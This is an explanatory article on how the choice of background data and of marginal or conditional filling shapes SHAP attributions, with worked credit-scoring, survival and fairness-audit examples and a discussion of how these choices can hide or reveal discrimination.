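# How the choice of data determines SHAP explanations, and how that choice can be used to mislead

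## What does SHAP compute, and where do the data enter?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each input a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and an average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

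SHAP is often used in credit. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit-risk model turns down. The explanation lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the features that mattered most. Alice presumably wants to know why the bank refused her. According to *Do Not Explain Without Context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021), the usual SHAP calculation explains something somewhat different, namely why a customer's prediction differs from a baseline. That baseline is calculated from other people's data, and someone has to choose which people to include.

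### Dividing a prediction among the features

A feature is one input of the model, such as monthly income or the number of late payments. The prediction is the model's output for one case, here an estimated probability that the applicant will default. Shapley's rule belongs to cooperative game theory, in which players earn something together and then have to split it. In SHAP the features are the players. A coalition is a subset of the features that the calculation treats as known while it treats the others as absent. The value function, v, gives the model's expected output when only the features in a coalition S are known. If F is the full set of features, the attribution of feature i is

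φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins a coalition that lacked it. The first is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and taking the mean of the jumps that occur when i's turn comes. Two features allow only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

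φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

Averaging over orders can change how much credit each feature gets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) examines an older heuristic for decision trees that uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. On a tree that checks whether several conditions all hold, the heuristic gives the conditions near the root much less credit than those near the leaves, though all the conditions deserve equal credit.

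Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all four of the following requirements. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the whole amount, v(F) − v(∅). Symmetry requires two features that change the output equally in every coalition to receive equal attributions. The null-player property requires a feature that changes nothing in any coalition to receive zero. Linearity requires that if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two, so the attributions for the average of two models are the averages of the attributions for each.

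Lundberg and Lee derive uniqueness from a slightly different list of properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness gives zero attribution to any input absent from the case being explained. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs.

These theorems are about the division and take the value function v as given. Under the same requirements, a different value function yields a different set of attributions that is also unique. The requirements do not determine v, so the mathematical guarantee does not help choose the data.

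### Filling in the absent features

A trained credit model generally needs a value in every field, so it cannot run on an application that gives the income but leaves the late payments blank. An earlier method, called Shapley regression values, gets around this by training a separate model for every subset of the features. Ten features would require 1,024 models, including one with no features, and the result would describe all of those models, not just the one the bank uses.

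SHAP keeps the single model and fills the blanks with values from other cases. It runs the model on the completed rows and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)]

Here f is the model, x is the case being explained, and x_S contains the applicant's values for the features in the coalition. Z is a random case from the background distribution, and it supplies the values of the remaining features. In practice, a finite background dataset stands in for that distribution, and the expectation becomes an average over its rows.

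Lundberg and Lee started from a different definition, the expected output given the known values, and derived this formula by assuming that the features are independent. The formula therefore describes marginal SHAP, which draws values for the absent features without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP uses the original definition, and the two can disagree when features are correlated.

Suppose a bank uses a model that predicts an applicant's probability of default from two features, income and late payments. The model starts every applicant at 0.10, then adds 0.20 for a low income, 0.20 for any late payment, and a further 0.30 when both apply. An applicant with a low income and late payments gets 0.80, and the bank refuses the loan. The background dataset holds four earlier applicants.

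| Background row | Prediction for the row itself | Applicant's income, row's payment record | Row's income, applicant's payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no late payments | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High income, no late payments | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Low income, no late payments | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Low income, late payments | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.55 |

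The three averages are v(∅) = 0.325, v({income}) = 0.425 and v({late payments}) = 0.55. When both features are known, v is 0.80. The SHAP value of income is ½(0.425 − 0.325) + ½(0.80 − 0.55) = 0.175, and that of late payments is ½(0.55 − 0.325) + ½(0.80 − 0.425) = 0.30. They add up to 0.475, which is the prediction of 0.80 minus the average prediction of 0.325.

The same equality holds for any model. Whatever the order in which the features appear, the jumps start at v(∅) and finish at v(F), so they add up to the difference between the two. Once every feature is known there is nothing left to fill, and v(F) is the prediction f(x). With no feature known, each background row passes through the model unaltered, and v(∅) is the average prediction over the background. Therefore

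φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − (average prediction over the background)

Because of linearity, the attributions against four rows are the mean of the attributions against each row alone. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) presents the calculation this way, first explaining the difference between the case and one baseline row, then averaging over the background. In the example, the applicant's income gets 0.35 against each of the two high-income rows and zero against each of the two low-income rows, which have the same income as the applicant. The mean is 0.175, as before. Each background row therefore contributes a definite amount to each attribution, and anyone with the rows and the model can compute that amount in advance.

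SHAP attributions depend on the background data even when the model is linear. In a linear model, the marginal attribution of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background mean, w(x − E[x]). A reader who knows the weight and the applicant's income still cannot tell whether the attribution is positive or negative without knowing how that income compares with the background mean.

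### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Computing v for every coalition soon becomes slow. With ten features and 100 background rows, each explanation already requires 102,400 completed rows. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 cases from a ten-feature credit dataset, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. This computing time is the main practical reason for keeping backgrounds small.

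KernelSHAP works with any model, since it needs only the outputs. It takes a sample of coalitions, writes each one as a row of ones and zeros (known or absent), computes v for it, and fits a weighted linear regression of v on those rows. The coefficients are the attributions. For a coalition of s features out of M the weight is

(M − 1) / [ (M choose s) × s × (M − s) ]

Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights recovers the Shapley values. The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the attributions to add up exactly. If the software evaluates only some of the coalitions, the attributions are estimates with sampling noise.

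TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for decision trees and for models that combine many of them, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It uses the structure of the trees to compute the values exactly in polynomial time, whereas the general method takes exponential time. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations of their kidney-disease data alone. TreeSHAP adds no sampling noise of its own, but its values are exact only for a given value function. If the background data are poorly chosen, the values are still relative to those data.

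### What the software does by default

Most users meet these choices as default settings in the Python library, also named SHAP. By default, its KernelExplainer re-evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features for each prediction it explains. Another default is easy to miss. According to the documentation since version 0.47.0, the regression selects the top ten features, which leaves out the rest when a model has more than ten.

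The default for tree models has changed. In 2019, TreeExplainer followed the branches of the tree unless the user chose otherwise. According to SHAP's documentation, the current "auto" setting uses marginal filling, labelled "interventional", when the user supplies a background dataset. Otherwise, it weights the branches by the number of training cases that went down each path, a count stored in the model object, so the training data serve as the background. For a two-class XGBoost model (a widely used kind of boosted trees), the default attributions add up in log-odds, so they should not be read as percentage points of probability.

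Laberge and colleagues reported in 2022 that two of the SHAP library's explainers, ExactExplainer and TreeExplainer, by default cut any background of more than 100 rows to 100 rows chosen at random. SHAP's current documentation still gives a maximum of 100 samples for the component that fills in tabular features, with subsampling above that limit. The maintainers recommend 100 to 1,000 random rows for TreeExplainer, so someone who supplies 1,000 may unintentionally use only 100 of them.

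CloseChoice (2024) proposed a change to the library's code, *improve transparency concerning background samples*, with a warning that would have shown users how to raise the limit. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) describe a weaker remedy. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, logs an INFO-level message when it subsamples the background, but Python does not display INFO messages unless the user turns them on. An analyst who wants 1,000 background rows should set the maximum explicitly and count the rows that the explainer holds.

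For KernelExplainer, the maintainers instead suggest using the whole training set as background when the problem is small. For larger problems they suggest a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the rows with a few weighted cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues object that such a summary changes what is being estimated. Attributions computed against cluster centres are Shapley values for a compressed background distribution, and they need not approximate the values for the original rows.

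The R package *kernelshap* has a different default. According to its RDocumentation page, if the user specifies no background, the package samples 200 rows from those the user wants explained. This is harmless if those rows are a fair sample of all applicants. But if an analyst loads only refused applicants, the package compares each one with other refused applicants, without anyone having chosen that comparison.

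### Training data, test data and the data used for explaining

Training data are used to fit a model, and test data to measure its accuracy on cases it has not seen. Explaining a prediction also requires two easily confused kinds of data, the cases being explained and the background rows that fill in absent features. Woźnica and colleagues call the data selected for an explanation "exploratory" and note that they need not be the training or test set. For example, a bank might fit its model on four-fifths of its loans from 2018 to 2022, test it on the rest, and explain a refusal in 2026 using the previous month's applicants as background rows.

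The first two sets are generally expected to be independent samples from the same process. There is no such rule for the background, because the right rows depend on the question, and a customer and a bank's risk department may reasonably ask different questions. A reader also can't tell from the attributions which rows the analyst used. Subtracting the sum of the attributions from the prediction gives only the model's average prediction over the background, and very different groups of applicants can have the same average.

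## How does the reference population change the explanation of one prediction?

Marginal SHAP can give different explanations of the same refusal for two background groups of applicants with the same average prediction, because the explanation depends on more than that average. For a simple model, the effect of the reference population is easy to work out by hand.

### One background row at a time

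As in the loan example with four background rows, the attributions of a case x against n rows are the mean of its attributions against each row z alone:

φⱼ(x; background) = (1/n) × Σ over rows z of φⱼ(x; z)

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this for any background distribution. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, use the same identity to build a method for chains of models. The identity fails for conditional SHAP, in which the known values also affect each row's weight.

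The identity also holds for models with interactions. SHAP's documentation page *Explaining a simple OR function* uses a simulated version of the Titanic disaster in which all women and children survive and all adult men die. The model predicts survival from two yes-or-no features, being young and being female, and the prediction to be explained is for a boy. Compared with an adult man, the boy gets 1 for being young and 0 for not being female. Compared with an adult woman, who also survived, he gets 0.5 and −0.5. Compared with another child, he gets zero for both. A background of non-survivors contains only adult men, so the software returns 1 and 0. With the training set as background, it returns 0.385 and −0.145.

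A background of 24 adult men, 29 adult women and 47 children would produce those last figures. Using all 40,000 rows of the simulated dataset would give 0.375 and −0.125, because each combination of the two features makes up about a quarter of the rows. The library's limit of 100 background rows probably explains the difference.

A feature gets zero attribution against any background row that has the same value as the case. Even a feature the model relies on heavily can therefore get a small attribution if most of the background shares the case's value. Merrick and Taly give the example of a removal firm whose model recommends only applicants who are both male and good at lifting. In their population, 90% are men, half are good lifters, and all the good lifters are men. A male applicant who lifts well gets 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, though the model treats the two conditions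 identically. If the background contained only the women, he would get 0.5 for each.

### A credit score with two features

In a linear model, changing feature j moves the output by the same amount whichever other features are known, which is why the linear formula given earlier needs only the feature's coefficient wⱼ and its background mean:

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − background mean of feature j)

How widely wages vary in the background, or whether high earners also save more, has no effect on the result.

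Woźnica and colleagues use such a model to answer the objection that conflicting explanations come from complicated models. Their credit score is

score = 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings

The customer has wages of 40 and savings of 35. Defaulters average wages of 25 and savings of 40, and people who repaid (payers) average 75 and 60. The paper labels each pair (savings, wages), but in that order wages would get a negative attribution against either group, which contradicts the paper's stated result. The figures here therefore treat the first number as wages. The paper says only that defaulters make up a large share of the population, so the two mixes in the table are illustrative.

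| Background | Mean score | Attribution of wages | Attribution of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers only | 165.0 | −58.3 | −16.7 |
| Defaulters only | 68.3 | +25.0 | −3.3 |
| 20% payers, 80% defaulters | 87.7 | +8.3 | −6.0 |
| 50% payers, 50% defaulters | 116.7 | −16.7 | −10.0 |

The customer's score is 90 whichever reference population is used. Her wages make the only positive contribution when 20% of that population are payers, but the largest negative one when all of them are. The population's mean wage is 25 + 50p, where p is the share of payers, so the contribution of her wage of 40 turns negative once payers exceed 30%. The average score rises above hers sooner, at about 22% payers. At 25%, she is 2.5 points below average, but her wages still have a SHAP value of +4.2.

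Two reference groups with the same average score can still give different explanations. A group of applicants with mean wages of 45 and mean savings of 19 has a mean score of 87.7, the same as the mix with 20% payers. Compared with this group, the customer's wages get −8.3 and her savings +10.7. Both signs are the opposite of those for the mix, although the total is still +2.3.

Woźnica and colleagues prefer the comparison with payers for a customer who asks what she must do to get the loan. It gives her more useful advice than a comparison in which her low wages count as a strength. But −58.3 measures how far her wages put her behind the average payer, and she may not need to match the average payer to be approved. If the bank approved everyone above 120, 18 more units of wages would be enough, about half the gap of 35.

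In a model with interactions, a feature's attribution does not measure how much the prediction would change if only that feature moved to its reference value. The applicant with a low income and late payments has a predicted default probability of 0.80. When she is compared with someone who has a high income and no late payments, her income gets an attribution of 0.35, but raising her income alone would lower the prediction by 0.50.

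### A borrower and a goalkeeper

The same paper reports two cases based on real data. One uses a public credit dataset and a gradient-boosted model with ten variables describing each customer's finances. Woźnica and colleagues chose an applicant who had defaulted but whose prediction was close to the median, and explained that prediction separately against all applicants, payers and defaulters.

Monthly income was the most important variable when the applicant was compared with all applicants or with payers. In the comparison with defaulters, income mattered less than the number of payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit. Revolving credit use lowered the prediction in that comparison but raised it in the other two. By the averaging identity, the attributions against all applicants are the average of those against payers and those against defaulters, weighted by group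 size. Most people in the data repaid, so the explanations against all applicants and against payers were similar.

For the bank, the paper recommends comparing this applicant with defaulters, because the bank would want to know why the model did not rate a future defaulter as riskier. That question concerns a mistake by the model, so it makes sense only after the outcome is known.

The other case is a model that predicts the market value of footballers from data for the video game *FIFA*. Yuriy Lodygin, a goalkeeper, has a score of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes. When he is compared with all players, reflexes get the largest positive attribution, which is unsurprising because most footballers are not goalkeepers. The attribution is smaller but still positive when he is compared with all goalkeepers. It turns negative when he is compared with the most highly valued goalkeepers, who mostly have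 better reflexes than he does. All three calculations are correct for the same player and model, but only the last identifies reflexes as something to improve.

### Attributions as contrasts

Merrick and Taly offer a way to interpret such disagreements. They draw on cognitive psychology to argue that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one or more normal outcomes. On this reading, an attribution identifies what separates a case from a particular set of other cases, so changing the reference population changes the question being answered. If grading software gives a student a B+, the sensible comparison is with work that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class's work. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person who needs the explanation to choose the references deliberately instead of leaving the choice to the software.

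They tested the idea on loans from Lending Club, an American lending company. Their model predicted default from five features, and they assumed a threshold that accepts 15% of applications. They examined a high-income borrower who is rejected at this threshold because the model predicts a 0.28 probability of default.

| | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
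| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts ranks first in both columns. Debt, credit score and income make up about 0.07 of a gap of 0.23 in the right-hand column, but someone who saw only the left-hand column would conclude that they had nothing to do with the rejection. Sampling noise cannot explain this difference, because the 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007. Most applications were rejected, so the left-hand column mainly compares this rejected applicant with other rejected applicants.

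The model's decisions determine who counts as an accepted applicant, but people who repaid are defined by what they did after borrowing and can include some whom the present model would turn down. A customer who asks why the bank refused her presumably wants to be compared with accepted applicants. Woźnica and colleagues use people who repaid as the reference population, which suits the slightly different question of how she differs from people who pay back their loans.

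Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on data from an American health survey to predict death within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex contributed most when the background was the general population, but when it was older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Epidemiologists would rarely compare a 74-year-old man with the whole population. Chen and colleagues recommend grouping people by characteristics they cannot change, such as age and sex, and using the matching group as the background.

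The recommendation was tested by hiding features in order of importance and replacing them with the average for older men. Attributions computed against older men did much better than attributions computed against everyone, but the test favored them because the replacement values also came from older men. The result confirms that a background of older men suits a question that compares the person with older men, but it can't show that this is the right comparison to make.

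*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* takes matching further and explains each person's result against healthy people within about two years of the same age. This keeps the ordinary effects of ageing out of the explanation. It also gives a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old different reference populations, so the two patients can have equal attributions for a biomarker but different levels of it.

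If a bank matches loan applicants by sex, comparing women only with other women, sex gets an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the model uses it. This explanation may suit a woman who wants advice about her finances, but it could hide sex discrimination from an auditor.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, points out that any background corresponds to some contrastive question, so the issue is whether it is the question the analyst meant to ask. An analyst who picks the background rows first can nearly always find a question to fit them afterwards, including when the aim is to mislead. The contrastive reading therefore helps most when someone writes down the question before computing anything. Even then, the population may be vague. "Accepted applicants" could mean all of them or only those who barely passed, and the grading example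 suggests the second.

### Should the training data be the default?

The simpler, opposing advice is to use the training data. Woźnica and colleagues themselves call it a good choice for audits, because it is the dataset explicitly tied to the model. A practical advantage is that it existed before anyone saw the explanation. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, similarly suggests that audits for systematic bias may need the whole population, while advice to an individual may need a comparison with similar people.

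*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as the two have the same distribution. This is sound, since two large samples from one population should give nearly the same averages. But the argument doesn't justify using the training data over a different population, so it doesn't help to choose between all applicants and accepted applicants, whose distributions differ by design.

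A training set may also differ from the population of real applicants. Lenders usually learn whether someone repaid only if they granted the loan, so the people they refused may be missing from the data. Analysts also sometimes rebalance the classes so that the training set contains enough defaults. In the credit example, suppose that 20% of real applicants are payers and that the analyst trains on equal numbers of payers and defaulters. The wages attribution is then +8.3 against real applicants and −16.7 against the training set. A customer given the second figure would see a number that partly reflects the analyst's decision to rebalance the classes to make the model easier to fit.

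Hentschel rejects using the training sample by default and proposes a different standard background. To explain why a prediction differs from the average, he uses only real observations whose predictions are close to that average. The usual background can include very high and very low predictions that combine to give the same average. His selection involves no random sampling, so repeating it on the same model and data gives the same rows.

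Hentschel acknowledges that his proposal, from a working paper on his own website, works less well when few people score near the average. In the credit example with 20% payers, few people do, because the average is 87.7 but defaulters average 68.3 and payers 165, and scores vary little within each group. Almost everyone near 87.7 would be a defaulter with an unusually high score, and few customers would want to be compared with them.

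The training data are a weak default reference population for explaining an individual decision, and the stated question should determine the choice instead. They are more defensible for an audit, if the auditor knows whom the dataset leaves out and whether anyone has rebalanced it. Using them fixes the comparison in advance but does not make it neutral.

### Dividing a gap between groups

An auditor often wants to know why a model gives one group lower scores than another. The pairwise comparisons extend to this directly. Take every member of group A, compare each one with every member of group B, and average the attributions. Laberge and colleagues show that the averages add up to the difference in mean prediction:

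Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … = (mean prediction in A) − (mean prediction in B)

In a linear model, each feature's share of the gap in mean score between two groups is its coefficient times the difference between the group means for that feature. Suppose that in the credit example women have mean wages of 40, men have mean wages of 50, and mean savings are equal. Women then score 16.7 points lower on average, and SHAP attributes the whole gap to wages. If the bank also subtracted 10 points from every woman's score, the gap would be 26.7 points, and SHAP would attribute 10 of them to sex.

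In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) had earlier divided such gaps differently. They in effect explained each person against the whole population, then subtracted one group's average attributions from the other's. If the two groups together make up the population, both methods give the same answer, because swapping the case and the background row reverses the sign of every attribution. Comparisons within a group therefore cancel out, and only those between the groups remain.

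A model can have an attribution of zero for sex and still make different predictions for men and women. Begley and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex. The new model did not use sex, and the attribution for sex fell to zero. But the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases. The attributions for marital status and relationship rose because the new model used them as substitutes for sex.

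Begley and colleagues consider the zero correct, since the output no longer depended directly on sex. They stress that the total is harder to hide than any single attribution, because the attributions must still add up to the gap. The single attribution matters more in a case described by Laberge and colleagues, where a company admits that its model favours one group but argues that acceptable features account for the difference. Decisions that depend on physical strength, for example, will be correlated with sex even if the model never uses sex. An auditor then needs to separate direct use of sex from correlation with it, and a near-zero attribution for sex supports the company's claim that there is no direct use. The calculation does not settle whether marital status is an acceptable reason for a lower score.

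Other constructions also need a reference point. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) treats the groups as players. For a yes-or-no prediction with equally likely outcomes, it sets the value of the empty coalition to 0.5.

The auditor also has to decide who belongs in the two groups. If the groups are all women and all men, SHAP divides the gap in their average scores, the usual measure of demographic parity, among the features. If the groups include only the women and men who repaid, to whom the bank would have been right to lend, SHAP divides the gap in their average scores instead. This gap may be much smaller or larger than the gap for all applicants, and different features may be responsible for it.

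## Should absent features be drawn with or without regard to the known ones?

After choosing a reference population, an analyst must still decide whether the values filled in for absent features should depend on the known ones. Suppose a bank compares a 24-year-old applicant with all other applicants. When the calculation treats her age as known and her income as absent, it can fill in the income of any other applicant, or only of those aged about 24. Researchers argued about this choice between 2019 and 2021, and both versions are still in use.

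### Three distributions

The formula v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)] covers all the common versions of SHAP, which differ only in the distribution Z_rest is drawn from. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) defines eight versions by their sampling distributions and compares them in a study with fraud analysts. Three of these versions matter most here.

| Version | Source of the absent features | Income filled in for the 24-year-old |
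|---|---|---|
| Fixed-baseline SHAP | one reference case, x′ | the same figure every time |
| Marginal SHAP | p(Z_rest) | the income of any applicant |
| Conditional SHAP | p(Z_rest given Z_S = x_S) | the income of an applicant of the same age |

Fixed-baseline SHAP is marginal SHAP with a single background row. It needs only one run of the model per coalition, but the result depends heavily on the chosen row. An average row may also not match any real person. In the loan example with four earlier applicants, the average row would have 0.5 for low income and 0.25 for a record of late payments, although each applicant can only have 0 or 1 for either feature.

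Marginal SHAP takes all the absent features from the same background row, so it preserves the correlations among them but not their correlations with the known features. Conditional SHAP preserves both. If the features are independent, the known values don't change the distribution of the absent ones, so the two versions give the same attributions.

### A model that uses one of two features

An example is the model f(x) = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both features are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and the case being explained is x = (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the two SHAP values sum to 1 in each version.

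| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal SHAP draws x₁ from its whole distribution, which has mean 0. Conditional SHAP draws x₁ only from cases in which x₂ = 1. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the formula for the mean of normally distributed features in such cases. With that formula, the mean of x₁ is 0 + 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8.

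Marginal SHAP: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional SHAP: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

When the two features have correlation ρ, the conditional attribution of x₂ is ρ/2, even though the model does not use x₂. This attribution approaches one half as the features become interchangeable. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives the same attributions as marginal SHAP, but a baseline of (1, 1) gives both features zero.

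### The causal argument for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) implies that the attribution of 0.4 is a mistake. The paper distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Observing that x₂ is high is evidence that x₁ is high too, but entering a high x₂ into the model changes neither the x₁ input nor the output. Since an explanation of the model concerns how its inputs affect its output, Janzing and colleagues conclude that absent inputs should be drawn from their ordinary distribution, without regard to the known ones. They need no theory of how age affects income, because their only causal claim is that the inputs produce the output.

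On this view, Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition was wrong, and the marginal filling they used to approximate it was right. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from bringing the approximation closer to the conditional definition.

Conditional SHAP can credit a feature the model doesn't use without breaking Shapley's rules. The null-player property gives zero credit to a feature that never changes v, but x₂ changes the conditional v from 0 to 0.8 in the table above. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) therefore proposed a stricter requirement, Dummy, which applies to the model itself. It requires zero credit for a feature if changing it never changes the model's output (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). Marginal SHAP meets this requirement, but conditional SHAP does not.

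Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to marginal SHAP, because it can give different attributions to features that the model treats identically. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ is 2 in half of them, the case (2, 2) gets attributions of 0.1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions should differ, because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual result. A fixed baseline with equal reference values would give equal attributions, but someone would have to justify the choice of baseline.

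Sundararajan and Najmi's broader point is that "the Shapley value of a feature" can refer to several different quantities. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they catalogued four: two based on conditional expectations, one on a fixed baseline and one on a randomly drawn baseline. One can argue that having four is not a flaw in any of them, because they answer different questions, but that argument works only if the person presenting the attributions says which one the software computed.

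Janzing and colleagues also explained linear models on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, and measured the error of each version of SHAP against wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). These results add little, because that is the marginal formula for a linear model, so conditional SHAP was bound to do worse whenever the features were correlated.

### When a zero hides dependence

A better reply to the causal argument comes from cases where direct use is not the only concern. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that very different formulas can make the same predictions for every real case, as f = x₁ and f = x₂ do when x₁ and x₂ always agree. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x₁ under the first formula and to x₂ under the second, while conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for both.

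The choice matters when one of the features is sex. Frye and colleagues repeated the census experiment with the model retrained not to use sex. The retrained model's marginal attribution for sex was again zero, but its conditional attributions were similar to the original model's and still assigned credit to sex.

Frye and colleagues treat the zero as a failure of marginal SHAP, whereas the earlier paper by Begley and colleagues considered it correct. Both readings are defensible, because the zero correctly shows that the model does not use the field for sex but wrongly suggests that its predictions carry no information about sex. A conditional attribution does not prove discrimination, however, since sex would get credit even if a model for a physically demanding job used only measured strength.

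### Combinations that never occur

The other objection to marginal SHAP is that it can run the model on impossible rows. It combines known values from one person with absent values from another, which may produce a person who could not exist, such as a retired 19-year-old. Researchers call such rows off-manifold or out-of-distribution because they lie outside the region that real data occupy. The model was not trained on data from outside that region, so its outputs there may be arbitrary, but marginal SHAP still includes them in the average.

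In the loan example, two of the four background applicants have high incomes and no late payments. Combining their incomes with the refused applicant's payment record creates two applicants with high incomes and late payments, a combination which none of the background applicants has. The model outputs 0.30 for this combination. Suppose another model outputs 0.90 for it and is otherwise identical. Both models make the same predictions for all four background applicants and for the refused applicant, but the different output for the two constructed applicants raises v({late payments}) from 0.55 to 0.85 and lowers the marginal attribution of income from 0.175 to 0.025.

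*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an analyst adds a third feature, X₃ = X₁X₂, to a dataset. When marginal SHAP fixes the first two features and draws the third from another row, the completed row is almost certainly impossible, because X₃ no longer equals X₁X₂. Someone who knows that SHAP runs the model on such rows can build a model that behaves differently on them than on real rows.

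Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the outliers from the other rows perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers when noise was lowest and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

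The result shows that marginal SHAP can go badly wrong, but outlier detection is close to the worst task for it, because the detector responds to unusual combinations of feature values and the calculation creates them. The same unrealistic rows don't distort the explanation of a linear credit score, since a given change in a feature has the same effect in every row. A defender of marginal SHAP can add that rare combinations are sometimes the relevant ones. The refused applicant may well want to know what the model would predict if her income rose while her late payments stayed on file.

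### The cost of respecting dependence

Aas and colleagues made the original case for conditional values. They argued that the value function should be the best guess of the prediction from the known features, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. For example, an income typical of 50-year-olds is a poor guess for someone known to be 24.

Conditional SHAP is difficult to compute because nobody knows the conditional distributions, and in principle it needs a different one for every coalition. The loan example shows how little data there can be to estimate them. Two background applicants have low incomes, and their average prediction is 0.55. Only one background applicant has late payments, with a prediction of 0.80, so that applicant alone determines v({late payments}). Income then gets an attribution of ½(0.55 − 0.325) + ½(0.80 − 0.80) = 0.1125, and late payments get 0.3625.

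Real datasets have more rows, but possibly none that matches the case on a feature such as exact income. Aas and colleagues propose several ways around this. One assumes that all the features follow a joint normal distribution, as in the example with correlation 0.8. Another, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for how the features depend on each other. A third weights each training row by its similarity to the case on the known features, with a "bandwidth" setting that determines how similar a row has to be to get much weight. A very small bandwidth relies on a few close rows and gives unstable results, while a very large one weights all rows equally and returns the marginal values. The similarity method worked well when up to about three features were known, and the two methods that assume normality did better beyond that, so Aas and colleagues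 also combine them.

In their simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The comparison treated conditional Shapley values as the true values, so it can show which method estimates them well but not whether they are the right values to use. The test by Janzing and colleagues has the same limitation, but it favours the opposite approach.

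Frye and colleagues train one neural network to generate plausible values for the absent features, and another to estimate v directly by predicting the model's output from whichever features are known. The direct method was more accurate and needed about a tenth as many model runs. On a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, the direct method's mean squared error was 0.0441, against 0.0436 for the best achievable result and 0.0634 for marginal filling. But its network has to be retrained for each model, so explaining a neural network may require a second one that also needs checking.

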